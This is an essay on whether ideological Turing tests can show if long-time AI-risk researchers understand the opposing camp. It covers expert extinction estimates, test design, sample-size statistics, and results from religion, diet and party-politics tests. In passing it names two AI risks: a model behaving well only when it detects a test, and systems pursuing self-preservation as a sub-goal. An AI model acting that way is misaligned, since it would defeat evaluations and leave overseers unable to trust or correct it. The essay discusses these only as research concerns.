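# Ideological Turing tests and the dispute over AI risk: does long immersion bring understanding of the other side?

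## Why long study of AI risk can be read as insight or as entrenchment

The dispute over AI risk concerns how likely artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction or a catastrophe of similar size. People who have studied the question for years still give answers that differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and each side says the other has not understood its case. An outsider who wants to rely on them has to judge whether long study has taught them something others miss or fixed them in a view they would keep whatever happened. An ideological Turing test, in which a person argues for a view they reject, is one proposed way to find out.

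### The two camps

An AI risk pessimist puts the chance of AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe at roughly 10% or more. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, is one. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In a September 2026 post that Fortune (2026) quoted, he put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". He was referring to future systems that can improve themselves and rated the risk from current models as low, a caveat that most headlines omitted, according to the website The State of AI. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a founder of modern neural network research, gave an estimate of 10 to 20% in August. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has gone as high as 99.99%.

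Pessimism in this sense is common in the field. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. Over half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or more.

An AI risk optimist thinks such a catastrophe is very unlikely, whatever they think of AI's other harms. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, calls any estimate a wild guess but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (quoted in Scribner). The day after Hubinger's post, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) told readers in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that they need not worry about extinction within five years, though he thinks AI is already doing damage. Later that month, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026)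 called most of the pessimists' scenarios "preposterous" in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*.

These people are not all answering the same question. Hubinger's figure covers only ten years, so it depends partly on how fast AI improves. Someone who expects slower progress could give a much lower figure for the decade and be just as worried about the century. "Doom" also means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation, or a loss of human control, to others. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction.

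The precision of the numbers is doubtful too. Axios notes that a 10% estimate inside a lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, and Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such probabilities is reporting a gut feeling. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) quotes Pinker's phrase for them, "moods with decimal points". Still, loose wording cannot explain the whole gap. In a 2023 adversarial collaboration (a joint study by people who disagree, to find what would settle or explain their disagreement), members of both camps answered the same question with the same deadline, and one camp's typical answer was more than a hundred times the other's.

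### What each side says the other has missed

Alexander and Pinker argued over this complaint in long open letters in the autumn of 2026, after Pinker declined Alexander's challenge to a public debate. Alexander's own estimates of the risk range from one in five to one in three, according to Pinker (2026) in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. Pinker argues that pessimists misunderstand intelligence because they treat it as a quantity of power and extrapolate it from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can know about the world only what observation and experiment have shown it.

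In reply, Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, says that he needs no such theory. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass humans. He reports "a surprising amount of trouble conveying this argument" to Pinker, and lists occasions in 2019, 2022 and 2023 when, as he reads them, Pinker doubted that AI would improve much further. Neither man is new to the subject (Pinker published his scepticism in a book in 2018), and each thinks the other has missed something elementary.

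Marcus sees a different gap in the pessimists' argument. Even if a machine is superintelligent, wants to take over, and cannot simply be unplugged, they still have to explain how this would lead to the death of every human being. Marcus writes that he has never seen a pessimist treat that question "with nuance and sophistication". He considers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best attempt so far, but finds it unconvincing on this point.

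The pessimists' complaint has at least one confirmed case. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes the dispute as a series of layers. The bottom layer contains the objections that occur to anyone who starts thinking about the subject, the next contains the standard replies, and the one above that contains the replies to those. He admits that his own objections came from the bottom layer until recently. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in which his main argument was that an AI would need wants to want to kill anyone. The recording never appeared, and Gowers suspects this was partly because he had offered Yudkowsky so little new.

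But people who do know the upper layers also disagree. Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, borrows the economist Robin Hanson's observation that small groups with counterintuitive beliefs develop an internal language, which outsiders seldom learn, so outsiders attack the conclusion in general terms without addressing the specific arguments. Pope, who had learned the language and called himself an "alignment insider", went through Yudkowsky's claims one at a time and put the chance of doom at about 5%, well below the pessimists' estimates, though still rather high for an optimist.

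### Two readings of the same ten years

Here, *immersion* means years of reading, discussing and working on the arguments about AI risk, usually among people who agree about them. *Insight* is confidence that rests on reasons and would change if they did. *Entrenchment* is confidence that persists because of habit, loyalty or investment, and would remain even if the reasons for it no longer held.

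A person with insight can be wrong, because good reasons sometimes mislead, and an entrenched person can be right by luck. But an outsider can learn something from the confidence of a person with insight, because that person would be less confident if their reasons were worse. An entrenched person would sound equally sure either way. Most people presumably have some insight and some entrenchment.

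Anna, an invented researcher, began reading about AI risk in 2016 and has worked on it ever since. She puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 30%, about the same as ten years ago. At first she worried mainly that a machine would pursue one badly specified goal completely literally. After the arrival of language models, which learn from human writing and handle ordinary instructions well, she dropped that worry and took up another, that a model might learn to behave well only when it detects a test. She can answer most objections within a minute. Her closest friends work in the same field, and she turned down a better-paid job to stay in it.

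All of this can be read as insight. Anna gave up an argument when the evidence turned against it, and her estimate held steady because a new reason of similar weight had replaced the old one. She answers quickly because she worked through the objections years ago. Her friends and salary are what one would expect of someone who took her own conclusion seriously.

The same history fits entrenchment equally well. Her estimate of 30% has stayed the same for a decade while her reasons for it have changed. She and her colleagues rehearse her quick answers with each other, and none of them has much reason to look for weaknesses. If she changed her mind now, she would lose a career, some friendships and the belief that she had spent ten years well. The same could be said of an optimist, such as an engineer who has called talk of extinction absurd since 2016, at first because AI systems could not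 do arithmetic and now because they have no goals of their own.

Survey data have the same ambiguity. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning how well they knew eight technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. About 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such safety concepts. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale, close to strong disagreement, when asked whether people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, while academics averaged 3.27.

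Perhaps people who learn the arguments come to accept them. Or perhaps people who already worry go on to read the safety literature, which would produce the same correlation even if they learned nothing from it. Field's sample cannot separate these two explanations. It also contained only about ten safety researchers, the most important group for this question, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme. Optimists can also point out that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning.

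### Why asking the researcher does not settle it

Whether Anna has gained insight or become entrenched depends on what she would believe if her reasons failed, and she and everyone else can only guess at that. If she is entrenched, she will still give reasons sincerely, because a belief held out of habit does not feel like habit to the person who holds it. She can also easily say "I would change my mind if the evidence changed," whether or not she would.

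Evidence of sincerity does little to show whether long study has led to insight or entrenchment. Alexander points out that the leaders of AI companies warned of extinction before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. This is a good reply to the theory that they give these warnings to sell their products. But it is weak evidence of insight, since someone who has said the same thing for fifteen years may have been right all along or may have stopped checking whether it is true.

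An outsider could instead try to judge the quality of Anna's answers, but Gowers's layers make this hard. Someone who knows only the bottom layer will raise an objection, hear the standard reply and be unable to tell whether there is a good answer to it. Consulting an optimist raises the same question about the optimist. Outsiders also have their own motives. Gowers writes that he actively resisted thinking about extinction risk, partly because he feared that doing so would give him moral responsibilities he would rather avoid.

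An outsider can notice the disagreement, which is itself a kind of evidence. Philosophers distinguish evidence about a question from *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how well someone has judged the question. Experiments on how AI systems behave are evidence of the first kind. Suppose Anna puts the probability of an AI catastrophe by a given date at 30%, then learns that an equally capable colleague who has studied the same experiments puts it at 0.1%. That is evidence about whether she weighed the experiments properly. Their odds, 3 to 7 and 1 to 999, differ by a factor of roughly 430. To move from the colleague's position to Anna's, a person would need evidence about 430 times more likely to turn up in a world headed for catastrophe than in a safe one, and by assumption Anna has no evidence that the colleague lacks. Some philosophers think that one body of evidence can reasonably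 support more than one degree of confidence, but a gap this wide is hard to explain that way. Very probably at least one of them has made a mistake, either in weighing the evidence or in the assumptions they brought to it. The disagreement doesn't show which of them it was, so both of them, and anyone who relies on either, have a reason to be less sure.

Anna can most easily discount her colleague's 0.1% by denying that he is as well informed as she is. If he never understood the argument, his estimate should trouble her no more than a passer-by's would. It therefore matters a great deal whether the charge of misunderstanding that Alexander, Pinker and Marcus all make in their different ways is true, and people can check it.

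### The proposed check and what it assumes

Under the proposal, Anna would take a test that the economist Bryan Caplan suggested in 2011 for political disputes. She would write the case for optimism as an optimist would, and optimist judges would try to tell her text from texts by real optimists. If the judges take her for an optimist about as often as they do the real ones, she passes, and she has some claim to have understood the view she rejects.

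To get from Anna's ten years of study to trust in her judgement by this route, an outsider has to make three inferences:

1. **Immersion gives the ability to pass.** Ten years spent mostly among pessimists must have taught Anna the optimists' case as optimists hold it. Knowing the versions that pessimists like to answer would not be enough.
2. **Passing shows understanding.** When the judges accept her text, it must be because she has grasped how the optimists' reasons fit together. A good ear for their vocabulary must not be enough to fool them.
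3. **Understanding shows insight.** From the fact that Anna knows why optimists are calm, it must follow that her own 30% rests on reasons and would move if those reasons failed.

Each inference could fail while the other two held, and modest doubts about each add up. If immersion led to a pass in 80% of cases, a pass reflected understanding in 80% of those, and understanding came with insight in 80% of the remainder, the whole chain would hold for about half of the experts (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). An outsider who has watched Anna pass doesn't need to infer from her immersion that she would pass. If an expert has never taken such a test, the outsider knows only how long the expert has studied and needs all three inferences.

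## How the test works and what counts as passing

The ideological Turing test began as a response to a boast by the economist Paul Krugman. In June 2011, in the interview *Books that Inspired a Liberal Economist*, Sophie Roell asked him whether liberals were so sure they were right that they paid little attention to conservative arguments. Krugman replied that, in his experience, it was conservatives who didn't pay attention. He thought liberals could give a coherent account of the conservative view because they listened to it, but that fierce opponents of Keynesian economics, the school that favours government spending in a slump, could not explain a Keynesian argument even roughly.

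Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, responded on the economics website Econlib on 20 June 2011. He left the words "in my experience" out of his quotation, which made Krugman's remark seem more sweeping than it was. But he thought Krugman had described something measurable. In the original Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed, a judge converses with a computer and a human and tries to tell which is which. Caplan's version replaces the computer with a political opponent.

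Caplan would enter a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals who, like him, had PhDs in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on which one was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers voting. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman. He reasoned that economics programmes teach Krugman's worldview, while students have to learn libertarian ideas in their spare time. He also made a much larger claim than the bet required, calling the ability to pass "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom".

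The bet has no pass mark. If Caplan fooled 30% of his voters and Krugman fooled 20%, Caplan would win, but both would have done badly, since voters guessing at random would miss the imitator five times in six. The comparison also depends on more than skill. Daniel Kuehn, a commenter on a later Econlib (2013) post about the test, pointed out that a good score may only mean that one side is easier to mimic or fool.

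### What Mill, Rogers and Rapoport asked for

Caplan quoted John Stuart Mill, who made a similar demand in *On Liberty* in 1859: "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." Mill thought a person had to hear the opposing arguments from people who believed them, not just from his own teachers with the refutations attached, and then enter into the "mental position" of those people. He estimated that ninety-nine in a hundred educated men had never done so, including many who could argue fluently for their own opinions. His warning applies to Anna if she learned most of the optimists' case from fellow pessimists. But Mill was describing a way to study. The closest he came to describing a test was his mention of the medieval school disputation, which he thought was meant to ensure that pupils understood the opposing opinion as well as their own.

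The psychotherapist Carl Rogers proposed a simpler procedure. In his half of *Barriers and Gateways to Communication* (Rogers and Roethlisberger, 1991), a reprint of a 1952 article, he suggests that people in a quarrel stop and agree to restate the previous speaker's ideas and feelings, to that speaker's satisfaction, before making their own point. Rogers imagined a union and an employer doing this in a labour dispute. He also imagined a neutral group summarising each side of an international conflict and revising each summary until that side agreed with it.

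Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician and game theorist, brought Rogers's rule into the theory of debate. His book *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960) has a chapter on assuring opponents that one has understood them, followed by one on the "region of validity" of their position, the conditions under which it would be right. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later popularized a more demanding version, Rapoport's Rules, in which a critic should state the opposing view so well that its holder says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." An imitator in Caplan's chat room doesn't need to improve on anyone's argument, and might give herself away by doing so.

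### The parts of a test

In Anna's test, she is the imitator, the real optimists' texts are the genuine entries, and the judges accept or reject each one.

The economist Noah Smith, a critic of the idea, wrote on his blog Noahpinion (2014) that a proper test would need anonymity, several authentic holders of the view, and someone other than the tester to certify that they are authentic. He thought these requirements made real tests impractical, but researchers have since run large ones. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The ideological turing test*, recruited 200 people from each side of three contentious topics in Britain. Organisers still have to make several choices that affect how hard a test is to pass.

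The result depends heavily on what the judges know about the writer. The legal scholar Ilya Somin attempted the test by writing a liberal's case for government intervention, and more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), published three days after Caplan's post, Somin noted that his readers had known from the start that he was a libertarian and so had been on their guard. A commenter on Econlib made the same complaint about other early attempts, which were also signed.

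Judges who don't know that any entries are imitations will probably accept nearly everything, so a poor imitation will do almost as well as a good one. It is better to tell judges that some entries are imitations without saying which. Even then, how many entries they accept will depend on how many imitations they expect. Judges who think one entry in six is an imitation will accept most of what they read, while judges who think half are will reject many real optimists. Comparing acceptance rates from different tests is therefore of little use.

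Caplan wanted judges who hold the view themselves. The definition on LessWrong, a forum where many AI risk pessimists write, uses "outside observers" instead. This changes the test considerably, because outsiders can only compare an entry with their own picture of the view, so they may accept a caricature and reject the real thing. In a comment on Caplan's post, the economist David Friedman recalled supporting the conservative presidential candidate Barry Goldwater as a Harvard student in 1964. A friendly stranger went through the issues with him, had no ready answer to his arguments, and finally asked whether he was defending Goldwater as a joke. The stranger had nearly rejected a sincere defense because it was too good. Anna's pessimist colleagues might make the same mistake if they judged a test of optimism.

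Organisers must also choose which optimists write the genuine entries. Somin had imitated a liberal who respects mainstream economics and cares about overall welfare, which he admitted was the type most like himself. Optimists about AI vary at least as much as liberals do. Anna would probably find it easier to write like Quintin Pope, who argues in the pessimists' own vocabulary, than like Steven Pinker, who rejects their whole picture of intelligence. If she wrote like Pope and all the genuine entries came from people like Pinker, judges might pick her out even though she had represented a real optimist's view accurately. Somin's remedy was to specify in advance which kind of opponent the imitator should play.

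The people who really hold the view should also have about the same expertise as the imitator. Caplan, following the economist Don Boudreaux, wanted to compare intellectuals with other intellectuals, and people with others in their field. Among entries by casual optimists, Anna might stand out because she knew too much. An imitator could also be good at reproducing some of the other side's arguments and bad at reproducing others. One reader of the 2013 post asked whether the imitator should reproduce the arguments of that side's intellectuals or the "tribal" ones that, he thought, most people on that side actually rely on.

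The questions and the length of the answers determine how much of the view judges can examine. If organisers ask only for the main reasons to be calm about AI, Anna could pass by carefully paraphrasing a newspaper column. She would find it harder to prepare for a question about which fellow optimists are wrong, or about what evidence would worry her. Short entries tend to bring all the acceptance rates closer together, because a single paragraph gives judges few chances to catch a mistake and a real optimist few chances to seem real.

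Finally, imitators need an incentive, because without one a failure may show only that they didn't try hard. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025), researchers rewarded participants who convinced a judge, in a debate or in writing, that they held the opposing view.

### Three standards that people confuse

When people say that someone could pass an ideological Turing test, they may mean any of three things.

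They may mean that a holder of the view would accept the person's summary of it, as Rogers's rule requires. Suppose Anna tells an optimist colleague, "You expect AI systems to remain tools, because intelligence does not bring a wish for power with it," and he agrees that this is his view. He knows that Anna is a pessimist, he can ask her to change the wording until he is satisfied, and he is judging only whether she has the content right. This is a good way to make sure that two people are arguing about the same thing. But a colleague may approve a vague summary out of politeness, or reject an accurate one because it makes his position look weak.

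In a blind test, optimist judges read Anna's text among texts by real optimists without knowing who wrote which. Politeness no longer helps her, and the judges can use anything on the page, including tone and choice of examples. Somin suspected that his restraint had counted against him, since people with strong views often attack their opponents and he had not. So Anna might satisfy her colleague and still fail the blind test. She might also pass with a text that her colleague says doesn't describe him, because the judges decide only whether some optimist could have written it.

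Live questioning, which Caplan proposed, lets the judges press on a weak answer or raise a point that no published article covers. Experiments with AI models suggest that this matters. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) had people question either a human or an AI model online. With the most effective instructions they tried, GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, while real humans did so in 66%. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), researchers gave transcripts of such conversations to new judges, who could not ask questions. These judges judged the best version of GPT-4 to be human more often than they did the real people. Anna is not a language model, and a political or technical view may be easier or harder to fake than being human. Still, the result is a reason to put more weight on a live pass than on a written one.

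Another common definition makes it less clear what counts as passing, because it includes persuasiveness. EA Forum's *Ideological Turing test* describes the ability to state opposing views as clearly and persuasively as their proponents do, and Caplan used nearly the same words. But many real optimists write badly, and judges who rate persuasiveness will mark them down. Judges who are asked whether the writer believes the view may instead take clumsy writing as a sign of sincerity. If the purpose is to find out whether Anna can pass for an optimist, judges should assess whether the writer believes the view.

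### Why 50% is the wrong pass mark

To interpret Anna's score, we need to know how often the judges reject real optimists, since judges who are looking for imitations will reject some of them too. Without that rate, acceptance by at least half the judges doesn't show that she passed.

Whether a machine passes a Turing test can depend on the baseline. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) report that after a five-minute conversation, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for actual humans. They counted this as a pass despite the gap. In their 2023 paper, they had used the human rate as the baseline and concluded that GPT-4 fell short.

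The human baseline is the better model for Anna's test. If judges accept real optimists 90% of the time and Anna 55% of the time, they can evidently tell her from the real ones, even though they accept her more often than not. If suspicious judges accept real optimists only 40% of the time, Anna matches them by scoring 40%.

The benchmark is 50% when each judge sees one genuine entry and one imitation and has to choose the genuine one, because a judge who cannot tell them apart will choose each half the time. Jones and Bergen (2025) used this design in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, with each participant talking to a person and a machine at once. Participants picked the model LLaMa-3.1 as the human 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate for the people it was compared with. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, so an imitation can seem more genuine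 than a genuine entry. In Caplan's room of six, where voters look for the impostor, an imitator nobody can distinguish from the others should get about one vote in six.

Organisers of ideological tests could also include a weak imitator, as Jones and Bergen did with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966. In 2024, judges took ELIZA for human only 22% of the time. If they had accepted it as often as they accepted people, GPT-4's score would have shown only that the judges were easily fooled. A test of Anna could include a crude imitation by someone who has read almost nothing by optimists. If the judges accept that too, their verdict on Anna isn't much evidence.

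### How many judges it takes

Suppose 40 optimists judge a genuine entry and 28 of them accept it, a rate of 70%. Another 40 judge Anna's entry and 24 accept it, a rate of 60%. She is ten points behind, but some of that gap may be luck, since a different 40 judges would have given somewhat different answers. The standard error measures how far the gap would typically stray from its true value for this reason:

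√(0.7 × 0.3 / 40 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 40) ≈ 0.106, or about 11 points.

The true gap probably lies within about two standard errors of the measured one, between 31 points in the real optimist's favour and 11 points in Anna's. She may be as convincing as the real optimist or much less so. Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant only if it exceeds about two standard errors, or 21 points here. Anna's gap is smaller, so they would report that the judges could not tell her from a real optimist.

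A test of this size would usually miss a real difference of ten points. Researchers call the chance of detecting a difference that really exists the *power* of a test, and they commonly aim for 80%. For true acceptance rates of 70% and 60%, the number of judges needed for each entry is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 350.

The figure 1.96 comes from the convention about significance, and 0.84 from the aim of 80% power. Smaller tests do much worse:

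| Judges per entry | Standard error of the gap | Chance of detecting a true ten-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10.6 points | 16% |
| 100 | 6.7 points | 32% |
| 200 | 4.7 points | 56% |
| 350 | 3.6 points | 80% |

Passing a small test therefore means only that the test did not detect a difference, which is much weaker than evidence that no difference exists. With ten judges per entry, Anna would pass even if seven accepted the real optimist and only four accepted her. Under this rule, an organiser who wants people to pass can recruit fewer judges.

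The test could use the method medical researchers use to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. The organiser decides beforehand how large a shortfall to tolerate, say ten points, and passes Anna only if the results make a larger one unlikely. If the organiser accepts a 5% risk of passing someone who is ten points worse, and Anna is as convincing as an optimist whom 70% of judges accept, she would need about 260 judges per entry to have an 80% chance of passing. With fewer judges, she would be less likely to pass.

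Scores also depend on luck in the choice of texts, which adding judges does not reduce. Some real optimists are more convincing than others. Suppose that judges accept the average genuine entry 70% of the time, and that the rates for individual authors follow a bell curve around that average with a standard deviation of ten points. Then about one real optimist in six would score 60% or less, so Anna's 60% would be a fairly ordinary score for an optimist, even if thousands of judges confirmed it. With only five genuine entries, their average would be uncertain by about 4.5 points (10 / √5), however many people voted. Anna may also have had a good or a bad day, so a fair test of her ability would need several texts from her as well.

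Another weakness of Caplan's chat room is that all the voters watch the same conversation, so one slip by the imitator can affect every vote. Three hundred voters in one room therefore provide less information than three hundred judges who each question the candidates separately.

Tests can be large in party politics. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports a sample size of 1,648. AI risk optimists who know the debate well enough to judge Anna are much scarcer, and Field's survey on AI risk reached only 111 people of all opinions. A test with well-informed judges would probably have only a few dozen of them. If 70% of judges would accept a genuine entry and only 40% would accept an imitation, 40 judges per entry would give the organisers about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would miss most smaller differences.

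## Whether convincing the judges requires understanding

Suppose Anna passes a well-run test, with plenty of optimist judges and a fair sample of real optimists for comparison. People who recommend such tests think a pass reveals what she has grasped. The blogger Ozy Brennan, writing as ozymandias (2016), in *Intellectual Turing Test*, said that someone who can pass understands their opponents' positions "on a deep level", and LessWrong's *Ideological Turing Tests* uses nearly the same words. The reasoning seems to be:

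1. People who hold a view recognise it. They accept accurate statements of it and reject inaccurate ones.
2. Only someone who understands a view can produce a statement that its holders recognise as their own.
3. So anyone who convinces the holders understands the view.

Convincing the judges proves little about understanding if they are poor at recognising their own view or if an imitator can satisfy them with borrowed phrases. Since 2011, bloggers and psychologists have run enough tests on religion, diet and politics to check both possibilities.

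### How well people recognise their own view

Leah Libresco, then an atheist blogger, began a series of tests between atheists and Christians in 2011. According to a Volokh Conspiracy post at the time, fifteen people each answered four questions as an atheist and four as a Christian, so one set of answers was honest and the other an imitation. Readers rated every set on a four-point scale from atheist to Christian.

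Patheos' *Christian Round Winners* (2012), on the religion website that hosted Libresco's blog, gives the results for the Christian round. Libresco's own imitation convinced 78% of the 93 Christian judges, more than any real Christian did. The next best atheist convinced 66%, and the two worst convinced 23% and 27%. Libresco may not have been a typical atheist, though. Christianity Today's *Atheist Blogger Switches to Patheos’ Catholic Portal* (2012) reports that she announced her conversion the following June, after a long exploration of morality on her blog.

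The Christian judges were somewhat able to recognise their own side. Excluding one entrant labelled both atheist and Christian in the results, they believed the real Christians 58.5% of the time on average and the atheist imitators 49%. The 85 atheists who judged the same answers believed the real Christians 53% of the time and the imitators 55%. The Christian judges apparently noticed something the atheist judges missed, but luck could explain much of a nine- or ten-point gap across 14 entrants.

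Real believers could do very badly with judges from their own side, as the rounds with full results show:

| Round | Judges | Share convinced by the best imitator | Share convinced by the weakest genuine entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, answering as Christians | Christians | 78% | 30% |
| 2012, answering as Christians | Christians | 68% | 21% |
| 2015, answering one question as non-Christians | Non-Christians | 67% | 28% |

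Judges were best at recognising genuine entrants in 2012. According to Patheos' *Christian Round Winners [Turing 2012]* (2012), the top three entrants were all real Christians, who each convinced 85 to 88% of the judges, and only two atheists convinced more than 38%. Even so, most of the judges rejected two real Christians. Libresco wondered whether this was because her Christian readers were fairly conservative. If so, they were recognising only their own kind of Christianity.

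Judges also relied on cues that had little to do with the view itself. Caplan, who voted in 2011, described his method on Econlib (2011). He took a mention of obscure atheist authors as a strong sign of a real atheist. He took dwelling on the problem of evil (why a good God would allow suffering) as a strong sign of a Christian posing as an atheist, because he had rarely heard atheists make much of it. But an imitator could find obscure authors with a short search, and an atheist who had lost their faith over the problem of evil would look like a fraud. Caplan was never more than 80% sure of any answer.

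In the 2013 atheist round, two Catholics beat all five real atheists. Patheos' *Atheist Round Winners [Turing 2013]* (2013) reports that 42% and 36% of atheist judges rated them "very likely atheist", compared with 28% for the most convincing real atheist. Libresco wondered how many votes the winner got for mentioning "System 1" and "System 2", psychologists' terms for fast and slow thinking. Knowing those terms shows what someone has read but has no bearing on whether God exists.

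In 2015, Libresco asked which open question people would most like to look up in the back of the book. Patheos' *Sophisters, Economists, and Calculators Succeed on the Last ITT Question* gives the answers. A Christian professor wrote about whether markets could take over the protection of property and the rule of law from governments, and 67% of the non-Christian judges took him for one of their own. A real atheist wrote that they would not want to look, because an answer without evidence and justification was no use to them, and only 28% believed this came from an atheist. There were only 36 replies, so the percentages are rough. The professor's answer contained nothing about atheism, so he succeeded by not sounding like a Christian.

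Brennan's 2016 test was between supporters and opponents of social justice, in the sense of the online movement against racism, sexism and similar prejudices. *Intellectual Turing Test Results*, by the blogger Ampersand, reports that the best imitation of an opponent convinced 85% of readers. Another entry, apparently also an imitation, convinced 95% that its writer was a supporter. Ampersand, a supporter, wrote the second most convincing imitation of an opponent, at 75%, but Ampersand's honest entry tied for the least believed of those by real supporters. Ampersand thought readers might have doubted it because it was hurried and too short.

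Judges in a test about diet showed no ability to recognise their own side. In 2015 a member of LessWrong collected 13 short texts by vegetarians and meat-eaters, some sincere and some imitations, and asked 53 judges how likely each was to be sincere. About 51% of the judgements were right, no better than chance. On average, the judges gave imitations a 59% chance of being sincere and genuine texts 55%. Vegetarians were no better than meat-eaters at judging texts that claimed to be by vegetarians. Yet every judge gave at least one probability below 40% or above 60%.

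The organiser suggested that diet, unlike a religion or a political party, has few cultural landmarks by which members recognise each other. A commenter offered another explanation, that vegetarians and meat-eaters on LessWrong both reasoned in the forum's peculiar style, so an imitator needed only to write like a member. Most vegetarians elsewhere say that animals feel pain, and most meat-eaters say that eating them is natural, but the commenter recalled LessWrong's vegetarians worrying about the suffering of wild animals and its meat-eaters looking forward to meat grown in test tubes. If Anna and her judges all came from one small community, she too might pass just by writing like a member of it.

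Adam Mastroianni and two colleagues got a similar result in party politics with far more people. In their study, described in Experimental History, 902 Democrats and Republicans wrote at least 100 words on why they belonged to one of the parties, half of them truthfully and half not, with a bonus for convincing most readers. Then 746 other partisans read 16 statements each and guessed which were real, with a bonus for accuracy. They did no better than chance, even on statements supposedly from their own party. Overall, their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

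Mastroianni concludes that the two parties seem to understand each other about as well as they understand themselves. But his colleague Kris Nichols trained a statistical model on the statements, and it correctly sorted about 70% of them as real or false, so the two kinds differed in ways the readers missed.

So the premise that people recognise their own view is only weakly true. Christians could do it a little in 2011 and rather better in 2012, but Democrats, Republicans and vegetarians could not do it with a short text. Noah Smith, on Noahpinion, goes further and suggests entering a chat room whose ideology you reject and persuading the members that one of them is a fake. He bets that you can do it, and asks how well you would then understand the ideology you had enforced. He offers no data, but the believers who were misjudged in Libresco's tests make his bet look reasonable.

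### What imitators needed to know

Even a judge with perfect recognition might accept a text by someone who understood very little, as long as it contained no mistakes. Readers of Mastroianni's results raised this in the comments on Experimental History. One pointed out that nobody can tell whether the sentence "I am a Republican" is sincere, since anyone can write it, and asked why a paragraph should be much different. Another found many of the statements banal. A writer who sticks to what everyone knows about a party makes few mistakes, and a reader can't ask the writer for more.

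One commenter proposed a way to reward deeper knowledge. A Democrat imitating a Republican would get $10 for every Republican who believed the text and lose $10 for every Democrat who did. Platitudes would earn nothing, because they convince both groups. To make money, the writer would have to know something that Republicans recognise and Democrats don't. The commenter thought this would be impossible if the two sides understood each other completely, since they would have no secrets left to exploit. The scheme would also suit a test of Anna, who would lose money for every pessimist she convinced. But a writer could also make money without insight, by using jargon known only to optimists.

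Ampersand, an entrant in Brennan's test, based a character on the writer Cathy Young and asked how someone like her would respond. Ampersand also passed on a comment saying that various supporters of social justice had just written down their own criticisms of the movement and adjusted the jargon. Both methods take some knowledge, but writers who voice their own complaints don't need to know why anyone rejects the movement altogether.

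Eight of the nine supporters of social justice convinced at least half the readers that they were opponents, but only three of the eight opponents passed as supporters by that standard. Ampersand's commenters disagreed about why the supporters did better. One argued that people can oppose a movement from many directions, so almost any criticism sounds authentic, while supporters share a language that outsiders get wrong. Another replied that everyone sees their enemies as united and their allies as diverse and squabbling. If the first commenter was right, imitating an optimist about AI risk should be easier for Anna than imitating her would be for an optimist, because people can think extinction unlikely for many unrelated reasons.

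Brand and colleagues asked for arguments instead of personal statements, on veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each of 600 people gave three arguments for their own position and three that someone on the other side might give. Another 1,200 people then rated how strongly they agreed with the arguments, without knowing which side the writers were on. An imitator's argument passed if people who really held the view agreed with it as much as with the average argument from their own side. Between 54% and 71% of these arguments passed, depending on the topic and the side.

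These rates are encouraging, but they don't show how often the writers would pass for real holders of the view, because the raters were not looking for impostors and the texts had been edited. The researchers had put every argument into the first person and removed sarcasm and insults. One writer had described vaccine refusers as "idiots" who expected to become magnetic, and the edited version read as a sincere statement that the writer expected to become magnetic. The insult would have exposed the writer immediately in a test like Libresco's. The writers also had little reason to avoid insults or exaggeration, since they earned nothing extra for passing. Caplan says in a post on Econlib (2013) that people are tempted to exaggerate an opponent's position because this weakens the opponent's arguments, and that a well-designed test reverses the temptation.

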